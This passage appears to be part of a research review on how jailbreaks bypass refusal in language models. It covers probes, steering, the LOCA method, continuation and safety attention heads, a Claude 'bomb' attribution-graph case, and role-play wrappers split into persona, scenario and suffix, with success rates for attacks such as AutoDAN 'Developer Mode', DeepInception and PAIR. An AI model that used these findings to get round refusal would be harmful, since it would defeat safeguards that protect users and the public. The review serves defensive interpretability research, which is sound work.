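Ministral was the exception: its probes transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without explicit safety fine-tuning, so attacks may have had fewer defences to get around and worked in fewer different ways. But Ministral also produced many more successful jailbreaks, which gave the probes more examples to learn from.

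Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be a universal feature their probes cannot detect. This is plausible because jailbreak vectors transferred well between attack types when Ball and colleagues used them for steering.

### Steering with the probes

To test whether the probes had detected anything that affects the models' behaviour, Kirch and colleagues used them to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights, which moved every state in the same direction. A non-linear probe has no single direction, so they moved each state in small steps, each in the direction that brought the probe's output closest to a target value. States that start in different places can therefore move in different directions.

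They kept only steering strengths that left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. Within that limit, the small-network probes changed behaviour the most. Steering towards predicted success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, while steering away from it reduced harmful answers more than brief safety fine-tuning on the same data did. Probes built from a small transformer are also non-linear but worked less well, so non-linearity alone doesn't explain the result.

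The experiment is good evidence that the probes detect something that influences compliance. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks work through the same thing, because the steered prompts contained no jailbreak. The result also fits poorly with the idea that attacks have nothing in common, because Kirch and colleagues trained these probes on all the attacks together, and steering with them still changed how the models answered plain requests.

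### Finding the smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja argue for explaining one jailbreak at a time. The same strategy may succeed for a request about violence and fail for one about hacking, and a general explanation such as "jailbreaks lower perceived harm" cannot explain the difference. Their method, LOCA (short for "local, causal"), takes one successful jailbreak and looks for the smallest set of changes to the model's internal states that makes the model refuse.

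LOCA runs the model twice, once on the plain request, which it refuses, and once on the jailbroken version, which it answers. It then compares the two runs' predicted probabilities for the first token of the answer using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The goal is to reduce this divergence with as few changes as possible.

Each change affects one feature at one token. After matching the tokens of the two prompts, LOCA considers every token in the jailbroken prompt together with every feature direction v in a sparse autoencoder. Trying all these combinations would take too long, so it estimates the effect of each:

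estimated change = (slope of the divergence along v) × (v · h_plain − v · h_jailbreak)

Here h_plain and h_jailbreak are the states at the matched tokens. Suppose the divergence falls by 0.5 for every unit that the state moves along one feature, and the plain request is 3 units further along it. The estimated change is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. Another feature has a steeper slope of −2, but the two prompts differ by only 0.2 units, so its estimate is −0.4. LOCA chooses the first feature and replaces that component of the jailbroken state:

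h′ = h_jailbreak − v(v · h_jailbreak) + v(v · h_plain)

This resembles the reset that Yu and colleagues used, except that the new value comes from the same request rather than from an average, and only one token changes. LOCA then reruns the rest of the model, recalculates all the estimates and selects the next change. Recalculating matters because one change can make another unnecessary or more effective.

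Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to successful jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough, on average, to restore the first token of the original refusal. In the layers where the method worked well, the averages were about 9 in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary steering, by comparison, changes the state at every token of the prompt.

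Two earlier methods for finding the features behind refusal usually failed even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start. When Kumar and Ahuja gave LOCA these restrictions, it did much worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because neither was designed to explain individual jailbreaks, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them.

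### A "Developer Mode" jailbreak in Llama

The most detailed example is an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 of 32 restored refusal. The first increased a feature at the template token that names the assistant. This feature is normally active there after harmful requests, but the jailbreak had weakened it. The second change reduced a feature at a punctuation mark in the prompt. This feature is normally active on harmless requests to write code. The divergence was 0.77 after the first change and 0.04 after the second.

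Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt both suppressed a signal associated with harmful requests and made the request look more like an ordinary coding task. The second finding is more interesting because a study that measured only harm and refusal would have missed it. It is also plausible, since a developer-mode prompt shares some vocabulary with programming.

The explanation is much less clear in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. Most of them reduced features that seemed harmless but had little to do with the request. One was active on generic text, another on text about newsletters and website logins, and a third on descriptions of chemical companies. The last change increased a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. The method can therefore find changes that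 restore refusal without explaining why they work.

### Whether the local explanations are really different

Six changes are enough to restore refusal, but they may have little to do with how the jailbreak bypassed it, because LOCA takes every new value from a run in which the model refused. LOCA also picks the best change available at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

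The explanations may be less specific than they look. When Kumar and Ahuja matched the request's tokens at random, LOCA worked about as well. They found this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety-related signal. If so, many apparently different changes may restore the same general signal at different places.

The Developer Mode example fits this reading in part. Its first change restored a feature that responds to harmful requests, which is close to what one would expect under the single-signal view. But the feature also appears at a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harm, so it could represent either, whatever its label. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request. It chose template tokens more often in the middle layers, as one would expect if varied early effects fed into a common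 decision.

Sorting the explanations by attack family would show whether similar changes undo jailbreaks of the same kind. Kumar and Ahuja report no such breakdown, and their test set included only successful jailbreaks, so some attacks were much more common than others. Another useful test would be to apply the changes that undo one jailbreak to a different one. If this usually worked, a few general mechanisms would probably underlie the many local explanations.

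*From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, by Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), suggests that both levels may matter. In Gemma-2-2B, the groups of features that increased harmful output when amplified were largely specific to the prompt, but the layers where amplification worked best were much the same across categories of harm.

Because LOCA relies on the first token, it may also count refusal as restored when the answer is still harmful. In 10% of the successful Llama jailbreaks, the answer began with the same word as the refusal of the plain request, which left LOCA almost nothing to correct. Some of these answers began by refusing and then complied, while in others the prompt had dictated the opening. These cases were concentrated in a few attack types, so the error affects some families more than others. As a partial check, Kumar and Ahuja had Llama write full answers for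 50 jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the two earlier methods did.

### Pressure to continue an answer

Some jailbreaks are difficult to describe as hiding harm, weakening refusal or changing character. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied one that depends on where an agreeable opening appears. Llama-2-7B never gave a harmful answer when the opening was part of the user's message. Moving the opening to after the message, where the model treats it as the start of its own answer, led the model to give harmful answers to between 16% and 58% of the same requests, depending on the test set.

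To find attention heads that affected the outcome, Deng and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the jailbroken run into the refused run, and selected the heads that changed the model's predictions most. They then switched off each selected head during the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them rarer.

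The table shows the attack's success rate in Llama-2-7B on three test sets when the researchers removed three heads of a given type or multiplied their output by five.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |
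| Safety heads multiplied by five | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads multiplied by five | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak results from a conflict between continuing the text and refusing. Their results support this, but most of the successful attacks still worked without the three continuation heads, so other parts of the model must also push it to continue. They also defined the two types of head by their effect on the success rate, so removing them again mainly confirms that the effects add up. The amplification results and the comparison with random heads are better evidence.

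This explanation is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. It also fits He and colleagues' results for PAIR and GCG, which suggest that agreement can outweigh an active refusal signal.

### The same attack in different models

Deng and colleagues also found that safety heads seem to have different functions in different models. They showed the models harmful requests and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether each was harmful, while varying the strength of the safety heads. In Llama-2-7B, the heads apparently help the model detect harm. It classified 89.0% of the requests as harmful normally, 51.5% with the heads switched off and 96.2% with their output multiplied by five.

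Qwen2.5-7B recognised 97.1% of the harmful requests whether its safety heads were on or off. When Deng and colleagues multiplied the heads' output by five, the figure fell to 44.6%. They explain that the heads carry out refusal in Qwen, so amplifying them makes the model say "No" even when the correct answer is "Yes". This is reasonable, but such a large increase could also have disrupted the model in other ways. The study covered only these two models, scored answers with fixed rules, and stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so it could have missed changes later in an answer.

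The figures He and colleagues report also vary between models. The table gives the activity of each model's main refusal head under four of their seven attacks. As before, 1 is the normal level for a plain harmful request.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
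| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

DeepInception suppressed almost all of the refusal head's activity in the smaller Llama-2 model but left most of it intact in the larger one. GPTFuzz had a strong effect in both Llama-2 models and almost none in Vicuna-7B. An attack's effect on refusal in one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect in another, even within the same family.

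These differences may partly come from following a single head. In Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, the chosen head was active at about half its normal level even on harmless requests, so its activity is a less specific sign of refusal in those models. He et al. also found the important heads in the same positions in Llama-2 and Vicuna models of the same size, which suggests that related models share some of their refusal mechanisms. An attack may still affect those mechanisms differently in each model.

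### Harm that becomes visible partway through a sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to involve more than one route in a single answer. The prompt asked how to make a bomb without using the word "bomb", which the model had to assemble from other words. The model wrote the word and gave some information in one sentence, then refused to continue.

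The researchers used attribution graphs, which trace an output token back to the features that contributed to it. The graph showed that the model had not put the word together before writing it, although they had first expected that it had decoded the word internally and failed to refuse. Separate parts of the network each contributed a letter to the output, and no internal feature for the complete word was involved, so the model could not detect the harm at this stage.

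The model still did not refuse after writing the word. It represented the idea of a bomb and the user's request for instructions, but it had not combined them into a request to make a bomb. Features associated with harmful requests were only weakly active. To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened a feature for making a bomb at that point, which could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%.

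The model connected the two ideas only after restating the request in its own answer. The relevant features then reached about 80% of the activity they show on the plain request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. Changing one word in the disguised part of the prompt could make refusal likely at the same point. This sensitivity is hard to explain by attack family, because the attack and the harmful request stayed the same.

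As the sentence went on, grammar and consistency with the text already written made the model less likely to stop, and it refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers switched off features that respond to a new sentence and let the model's attention change as a result, it kept complying. The model therefore began its answer while the harm was still hidden from it, then detected the harm but continued the sentence.

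The researchers say that jailbreaks are diverse and probably use different mechanisms. A single case cannot establish this, but it shows how much a label such as "encoding attack" can leave out. Chen and Lindsey (2025) followed up in *Circuits Updates* by examining a failed version of the same jailbreak that spelled out the word "bomb" more openly. They expected Claude to refuse it for the same reason as the plain request, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. Instead, the features for the word itself led directly to the features for harmful requests.

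This suggested that the verb in the request hardly mattered, so Chen and Lindsey asked Claude how to detect a bomb, with the word spelled out the same way. Claude still refused, and answered as if the user had wanted to make one. When they asked the same question using the original disguise, it complied. Two refusals of almost the same request can have different causes, so an attack that removes one cause may leave the other in place.

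Chen and Lindsey suspect that the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks that Claude had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence. When they traced the refusal back, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent the parts of the model's computation that the features do not capture.

Repeating this kind of analysis on many prompts has so far produced little firm evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B with graphs for harmless prompts. Successful attacks tended to change the paths between features more, but mainly among attacks that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Weaker safety features did not predict success. Only four of the attacks worked, and removing the three most prominent new features did not restore refusal in any of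 them. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the graphs had so little in common that the measure of changed paths was always zero.

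## Do role-play attacks change the character or only weaken refusal?

In the persona account, role-play is a separate way to bypass refusal, in which the model answers as a character that is willing to help. In the two-signal account, the model still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it. Chua and colleagues' result for DAN is consistent with both accounts.

The two accounts differ mainly in what they imply about the refusal signal and how to stop the attack. If role-play only weakens refusal, the signal should be low whenever an attack succeeds, and restoring it should make the model refuse even while it stays in character. If the change of character matters separately, the model should still give some harmful answers after the signal is restored. Moving the model back to its Assistant character should stop those answers, perhaps by making it answer harmlessly rather than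 refuse, as Lu and colleagues often saw.

### Matched requests with and without role-play

The most detailed study of role-play prompts is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026). They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench and wrote a benign partner for each, with the same topic and form but no harmful goal. They put both versions into four role-play wrappers, which present the request as part of professional security or historical work, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, but only 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

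Role-play may not explain all of this drop. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not, so the comparison mixes the effects of adding role-play and removing that message. Gemma's template does not accept a system message, so this problem does not affect its comparison, and its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

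### Harm at the request and just before the answer

The researchers measured how differently each model represents harmful and benign requests, once over the tokens of the request and once over the post-instruction tokens. At each place, they subtracted the average benign state from the average harmful one. Let r be this contrast for plain requests and δ the same contrast inside a wrapper. The projection score is

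score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that it has no component left in that direction. Suppose r = (3, 4). If δ = (4, 2), the score is (12 + 8)/25 = 0.8. If δ = (1, 0), the score is 3/25 = 0.12. Here the contrast has shrunk to a fifth of its original length and turned so that its cosine similarity with r is 0.6, and the score is the product, 0.2 × 0.6.

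The real scores were close to these. The table gives the range over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score at the post-instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer refused | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

Qwen3 never refused an AdvBench request under role-play, so it has no scores for the second row. The pattern was similar on HarmBench and in smaller tests on Llama-3.1-70B and on Qwen3 with reasoning on. With some wrappers, the models refused only a handful of requests, but the gap between the two outcomes remained when the researchers left out the smallest groups.

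This is broadly what the two-signal account predicts. The difference between harmful and benign requests is still present at the request itself, but it is weak where refusal usually forms, and weakest when the model complies. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation.

The high score at the request is weaker evidence than it seems that harm recognition is intact. The researchers point out that instructions placed after the request cannot change the model's states there, so the architecture alone explains part of the difference between the two positions.

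The score also compares harmful requests in a wrapper with benign requests in the same wrapper. If role-play made both seem more legitimate by the same amount, the difference between them would not change and the score would stay high. The result shows that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, but it might represent the harmful ones as less harmful than it would without the role-play. The drop in perceived harm that Ball and colleagues measured could have happened here without affecting the score.

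### Restoring refusal while the role-play stays in place

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, the researchers added the missing part, r − δ, to the post-instruction tokens of the role-play prompts at a single layer. They did this for requests that the model had refused without the role-play but not with it. With the best settings, Llama again refused all of these requests in every wrapper. Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100%.

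If role-play changes harmful and benign prompts in the same way, as adopting a character might, that change cancels out in the subtraction r − δ. The repair therefore restored refusal without undoing any such shared change, which favours the two-signal account.

However, the best settings added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, and an addition that large may cause refusal whatever the attack did. The researchers also chose the settings on the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal on AdvBench by 99.2 percentage points with one wrapper but by only 0.2 with another, so role-play prompts may work in different ways even within one model.

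### Persona, scenario and suffix

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona (the role and assignment), a scenario (the framing around the request) and a suffix (the task, rules and output instructions that follow it). They tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and this time kept the system message the same across conditions. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

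| Added to the harmful request | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona, scenario and suffix each had little effect alone but a much larger one in combination. Across all four models, the scenario and suffix together, without the persona, raised harmful compliance 38.4 percentage points above the suffix alone and 53.7 points above the scenario alone. Adding the persona raised it by another 12.4 points.

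The persona figure is the least reliable of these, because the grader marked about 16% of its judgments as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified answer counted against the finding, the two larger effects would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points, and the persona effect could disappear or reverse.

A prompt can therefore break refusal most of the time without assigning the model a role. But the scenario might still change the character, since a model that continues a professional exercise may answer as one of the people taking part. If it does, this result doesn't count against the persona account.

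The personas were also mild. They were security and intelligence professionals, and professional roles lie towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. Such roles may hardly move the model away from its usual character, so their small effect is weak evidence about prompts that cast the model as a villain.

To test each part's effect inside the models, the researchers also shifted the states at the post-instruction tokens towards their average without that part, leaving the prompt unchanged. In prompts with a suffix but no persona, reversing the scenario's effect on these states cut harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. Reversing the persona's effect in the full wrapper cut it by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the Qwen models.

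The shift that reversed the scenario also raised the refusal rate on benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Some of the drop in harmful answers therefore came from the models refusing more in general.

### Three attention heads in Llama

A narrower intervention in Llama avoided most of this drawback. The researchers ran the same request with and without the scenario, keeping the suffix in both prompts. They copied the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 from the run without the scenario into the run with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points and refusal rose by 62.8. For the suffix, the largest effect came from the small network in layer 10 that processes each token separately. Replacing its output cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

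The three heads influence refusal under this wrapper. Copying their outputs in the other direction raised harmful compliance by a smaller amount, 20.5 points, so the heads account for only part of the scenario's effect. The researchers had set aside 258 requests for this test, but at least 230 had appeared in their earlier analyses.

Replacing the heads changed refusal of benign requests by at most 0.4 points. This is limited evidence that the replacement is harmless, because the model was already answering those requests badly. Only 14.3% of its answers gave useful help, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

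It is also unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying head outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one direction and raising it by 25 in the other. The heads may therefore respond to wording as much as to meaning.

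A search for connections between the influential parts also failed. Holding the layer 12 heads that matter for the suffix at their original outputs did not change the layer 10 network's effect, though it should have weakened that effect if the network worked by changing those heads. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that their results "establish combined influence, not a pathway". The term "safety relay" therefore describes a pattern across positions in the prompt, and the study did not find a mechanism that carries harm information from one position to the other.

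### How the model reads the user

Role-play often gives the user a part too, such as a colleague or a superior, and this could affect refusal without changing the model's character. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues studied this in Llama 2 13B (*Who's asking?*, 2024). They rewrote harmful requests to make the harm less obvious, and the model answered 39% of them. They then steered the model's impression of the user with vectors for traits such as altruism and selfishness.

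Subtracting the selfishness vector, so that the user seemed less selfish, raised the share of answered requests to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to about 42%. Making the user seem less selfish was therefore more effective than reducing refusal directly, at least with these vectors.

The researchers then tested how steering had changed the model's interpretation of the request by inserting the steered states into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motive. When they subtracted selfishness, the model gave more charitable explanations. For example, it described one request for misinformation as an attempt to write a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking. This resembles hiding the harm more than blocking the refusal, and it suggests that a role-play prompt could work partly by making the user seem trustworthy.

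The vectors also pointed in a similar direction to the refusal vector. At the layer where steering worked best, their cosine similarity with it was 0.88 for selfishness, 0.76 for power-seeking and 0.74 for unlawful users. Subtracting any of them therefore also moves the model away from refusal.

The high similarity values partly reflect the method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built every vector from yes-or-no questions and found that vectors based on "Yes" answers resembled one another regardless of topic. Similarity to refusal also cannot fully explain the results, because subtracting the refusal vector itself had a much smaller effect.

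### Persona and refusal directions in the same model

Two studies from 2026 bear more directly on this disagreement because they intervened on persona and refusal separately in the same models. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a compliant-persona direction, a refusal direction and a version of the Assistant Axis in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The three directions were nearly at right angles. The persona direction had a cosine similarity with refusal of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and with the Assistant Axis of about 0.1 in both models.

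Adding the persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent. The persona direction barely overlaps with the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel refusal. It also moved the model slightly towards the Assistant end of the axis, so by that measure a model can become more compliant without leaving its default character.

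Zhong and Li conclude that a persona controls whether a refusal signal, once formed, affects the answer. Their main evidence is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored it to 96.8%.

Part of this result was inevitable given the design. The researchers added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it there undoes their own intervention, and adding it there can't affect how refusal forms in earlier layers. Removing the direction at layer 22, after two more layers had processed it, is more informative, and this still raised refusal to 85.9%. But the persona came from steering, whereas a role-play prompt is present from the first layer.

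In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested real role-play prompts on Mistral-7B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a recurrent update instead of attention. Their persona direction is the change that the role-play text makes to a harmful request. They intervened on a layer's output before it was added to the residual stream. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

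| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba-7B, role-play prompt | Mistral-7B, stronger persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Remove persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Strengthening refusal was not enough to stop the role-play attacks in this table, and removing the persona did almost nothing. These results don't fit the simplest form of either account, that role-play only weakens refusal or that the persona is the whole cause.

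With refusal strengthened, Falcon-Mamba often opened with a disclaimer, then returned to the role and complied. Bosco and Srinivasan think the persona, which is still in the prompt, pulls the answer back to the role as the model writes. This may explain why the combination worked.

This is the best evidence so far that role-play does more than weaken refusal, though it may not change the character. The persona direction includes everything the role-play text adds, such as formatting rules, and the researchers did not compare it with the Assistant Axis. The Mistral result comes from a single run. A stronger push towards refusal made the text degenerate, so the experiment could not show whether more refusal alone would have been enough.

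The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions also depended on where the researchers measured it. In Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.52 to 0.76 in the residual stream, but −0.11 to 0.17 in the attention output. The positive values are surprising in Mistral, where role-play moved the residual stream towards the refusal direction and yet made the model comply. The refusal direction came from a contrast between harmful requests and ordinary instructions, so it may partly detect suspicious text.

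### A test that would separate the accounts

The two accounts may well describe the same event at different points, one at the end of the prompt and the other in the answer. A role-play prompt could change which character the model is about to play, and that change could then lower the refusal signal. If so, restoring either the character or the refusal signal might stop the attack.

The evidence supports weakened refusal more firmly than a change of character, at least for openly harmful requests. The refusal-related contrast fell in all four models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, and restoring it usually brought refusal back. But nobody has shown what lowered it. The results from Mistral and Falcon-Mamba also suggest that role-play changes something besides refusal.

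To settle this question, researchers would need to measure activations along the Assistant Axis, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction on the same role-play prompts. The requests should be harmful even without the persona, unlike some of the questions in the Assistant Axis study. Researchers would then reset one component at a time to its value for the plain request, much as Yu and colleagues did with refusal, while holding the other two at their values under the attack.

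If resetting the axis stops the harmful answers while the refusal component stays low, the change of character would be a separate route to those answers. If resetting refusal stops them while the model is still far from the Assistant, weakened refusal is the more immediate cause. To find out why refusal weakened, researchers could then reset only the axis and let the rest of the model respond freely. A rise in the refusal signal would mean that the change of character had lowered it. If the harmful answers stop only when harmfulness is reset, the role-play would have worked by making the request or the user seem innocent.

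Zhong and Li found that the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that researchers could reset one without much disturbing the other at the same layer. Later layers can still mix them, so researchers would have to repeat the reset through the rest of the network. They would also have to repeat it throughout the answer, because a model that refuses in its first sentence can return to the role in its second.

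## Why studies disagree about shared mechanisms

Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one type of jailbreak could stop many other types, while Kirch and colleagues found that probes often failed on attacks they were not trained on. Researchers also disagree about whether a model still recognises harm when a jailbreak succeeds. Differences in the studies' methods explain much of both disagreements.

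### Two tests of transfer

The two studies of transfer differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Ball and colleagues | Kirch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The same request with and without a jailbreak | Successful and failed jailbreaks |
| Layers | One middle layer | Average over all layers |
| Test | Subtract one attack's vector during another attack | Predict whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed |
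| Main models | Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT | Gemma, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Ministral |

Ball and colleagues' contrast includes everything a jailbreak adds to a request. A role-play prompt, for example, adds length, a fictional setting and often formatting rules, all of which affect its vector whether or not they help the attack succeed. Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks with other jailbreaks, which comes closer to isolating what makes an attack work, but their contrast mixes attacks that succeed often with attacks that rarely do.

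A control could show how much of the overlap between jailbreak vectors matters for success. In their preprint, Ball and colleagues included versions of several attacks with the key instruction reversed or made harmless, but they built vectors only from effective attacks. If subtracting a vector built from one of these altered versions stopped other jailbreaks as well as subtracting an effective attack's vector, the overlap would have little to do with why jailbreaks succeed.

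The choice of models may also explain part of the disagreement. Most of the evidence for transferable vectors comes from older, weakly defended models, and the results for Ministral suggested that attacks may work more similarly in such models. However, jailbreak vectors also transferred well in the three Llama models that Ball and colleagues added later, which counts against this explanation.

Even models with the same training can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each and measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two safety-trained copies of one base model, but at only 0.811 between models whose base versions were trained on the same data with different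 random seeds. The rates measure behaviour, so the internal mechanisms could still be alike. But the lower correlation is a good reason to compare vectors and probes in the same model, not just in similar ones.

### Why one intervention can stop attacks with different causes

Steering can undo a jailbreak without reversing what caused it. Suppose a model's refusal signal equals its estimate of a request's harm minus the pressure to comply, and the model refuses when the signal is at least 3.

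| | Perceived harm | Pressure to comply | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Request disguised as code | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Request with a demand for an agreeable opening | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The disguise lowers perceived harm, while the demand for an agreeable opening adds pressure to comply. Both attacks lower the refusal signal to 1, and raising that signal by 4 makes the model refuse in either case. Restoring perceived harm to 6 would stop only the disguise, because the demand for an agreeable opening never lowered perceived harm.

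The jailbreak vectors in this example are (−4, 0, −4) for the disguise and (0, 4, −4) for the demand. Their cosine similarity is 16/(√32 × √32) = 0.5, similar to many of the values Ball and colleagues report. The vectors also transfer between attacks. Subtracting the disguise's vector from the demand's state, (6, 5, 1), gives (10, 5, 5), and the model refuses, even though the pressure to comply is still 5 and perceived harm has risen to 10, far above its normal level.

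Attacks can therefore have different causes even when their vectors are similar and stop one another's attacks. The reset that Yu and colleagues used has the same limit, because it doesn't show what makes the refusal component fall. The attacks in the example share only their last step, so whether they share a mechanism depends partly on how we define the term.

Prediction is more sensitive to what happens earlier. A probe trained on the disguise could learn that low perceived harm predicts success. It would then predict failure for every request with the opening demand, since perceived harm stays at 6. A probe that relied on the refusal signal would work for both attacks, so the single-signal view needs an explanation for why Kirch and colleagues did not find one. One possible reason is that they averaged states over all layers, including early ones where the signal may not have formed.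 Another is that the probes could score well on the training data more easily without relying on the signal.

### How a probe can do worse than guessing

That easier way is to recognise which attack a prompt uses. Suppose role-play succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and a cipher on 20 of 100. A probe that only distinguishes the two attacks can predict success for every role-play prompt and failure for every cipher prompt. It will be right 80% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about why one role-play prompt succeeds and another fails.

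Suppose researchers then test the probe on a new attack with a fictional setting, and it classifies every prompt as role-play. It therefore predicts that every prompt will succeed. If only a fifth of them do, its accuracy is 20%.

If successes and failures are equal in number, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a lower score needs another explanation. One possibility is that the new attack works better when it reads less like fiction. If the probe detects role-play in 20 of 50 successes and 30 of 50 failures, it correctly classifies 20 successes and 20 failures, or 40% of the prompts. That score looks like evidence that the new attack works in the opposite way, but it could come entirely from a resemblance to fiction that has nothing to do with the mechanism.

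Probes can fail just as badly when there is no jailbreak. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate plain harmful requests from ordinary instructions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful datasets. In Gemma-3-27B, a probe that was 99.4% accurate on new examples from its training datasets detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

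These requests contained no attacks, so different jailbreak mechanisms cannot explain the failure. Much of the failure that Kirch and colleagues observed could also have another cause. Their probes had the different task of predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed, but they faced a similar change between training and test prompts.

### Detecting unfamiliar attack families

Results for jailbreak detectors depend heavily on which attacks are used to test them. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on internal states from nine attack families and tested it on the same nine. In Llama-2-7B, it stopped every attack from eight families and all but 0.74% from the ninth. The classifier could have learned the formats of those nine families, so the result is little evidence that it would stop attacks from a new one.

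In their plots of internal states, optimised jailbreaks usually lay further from benign prompts than plain harmful requests did. This distance probably reflects the prompts' unusual form rather than their harmfulness, since a jailbreak should not make a request more harmful. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found distinct patterns for jailbreaks even in base models such as GPT-J, which have no trained refusal to bypass. A detectable pattern may therefore be unrelated to how a jailbreak bypasses refusal.

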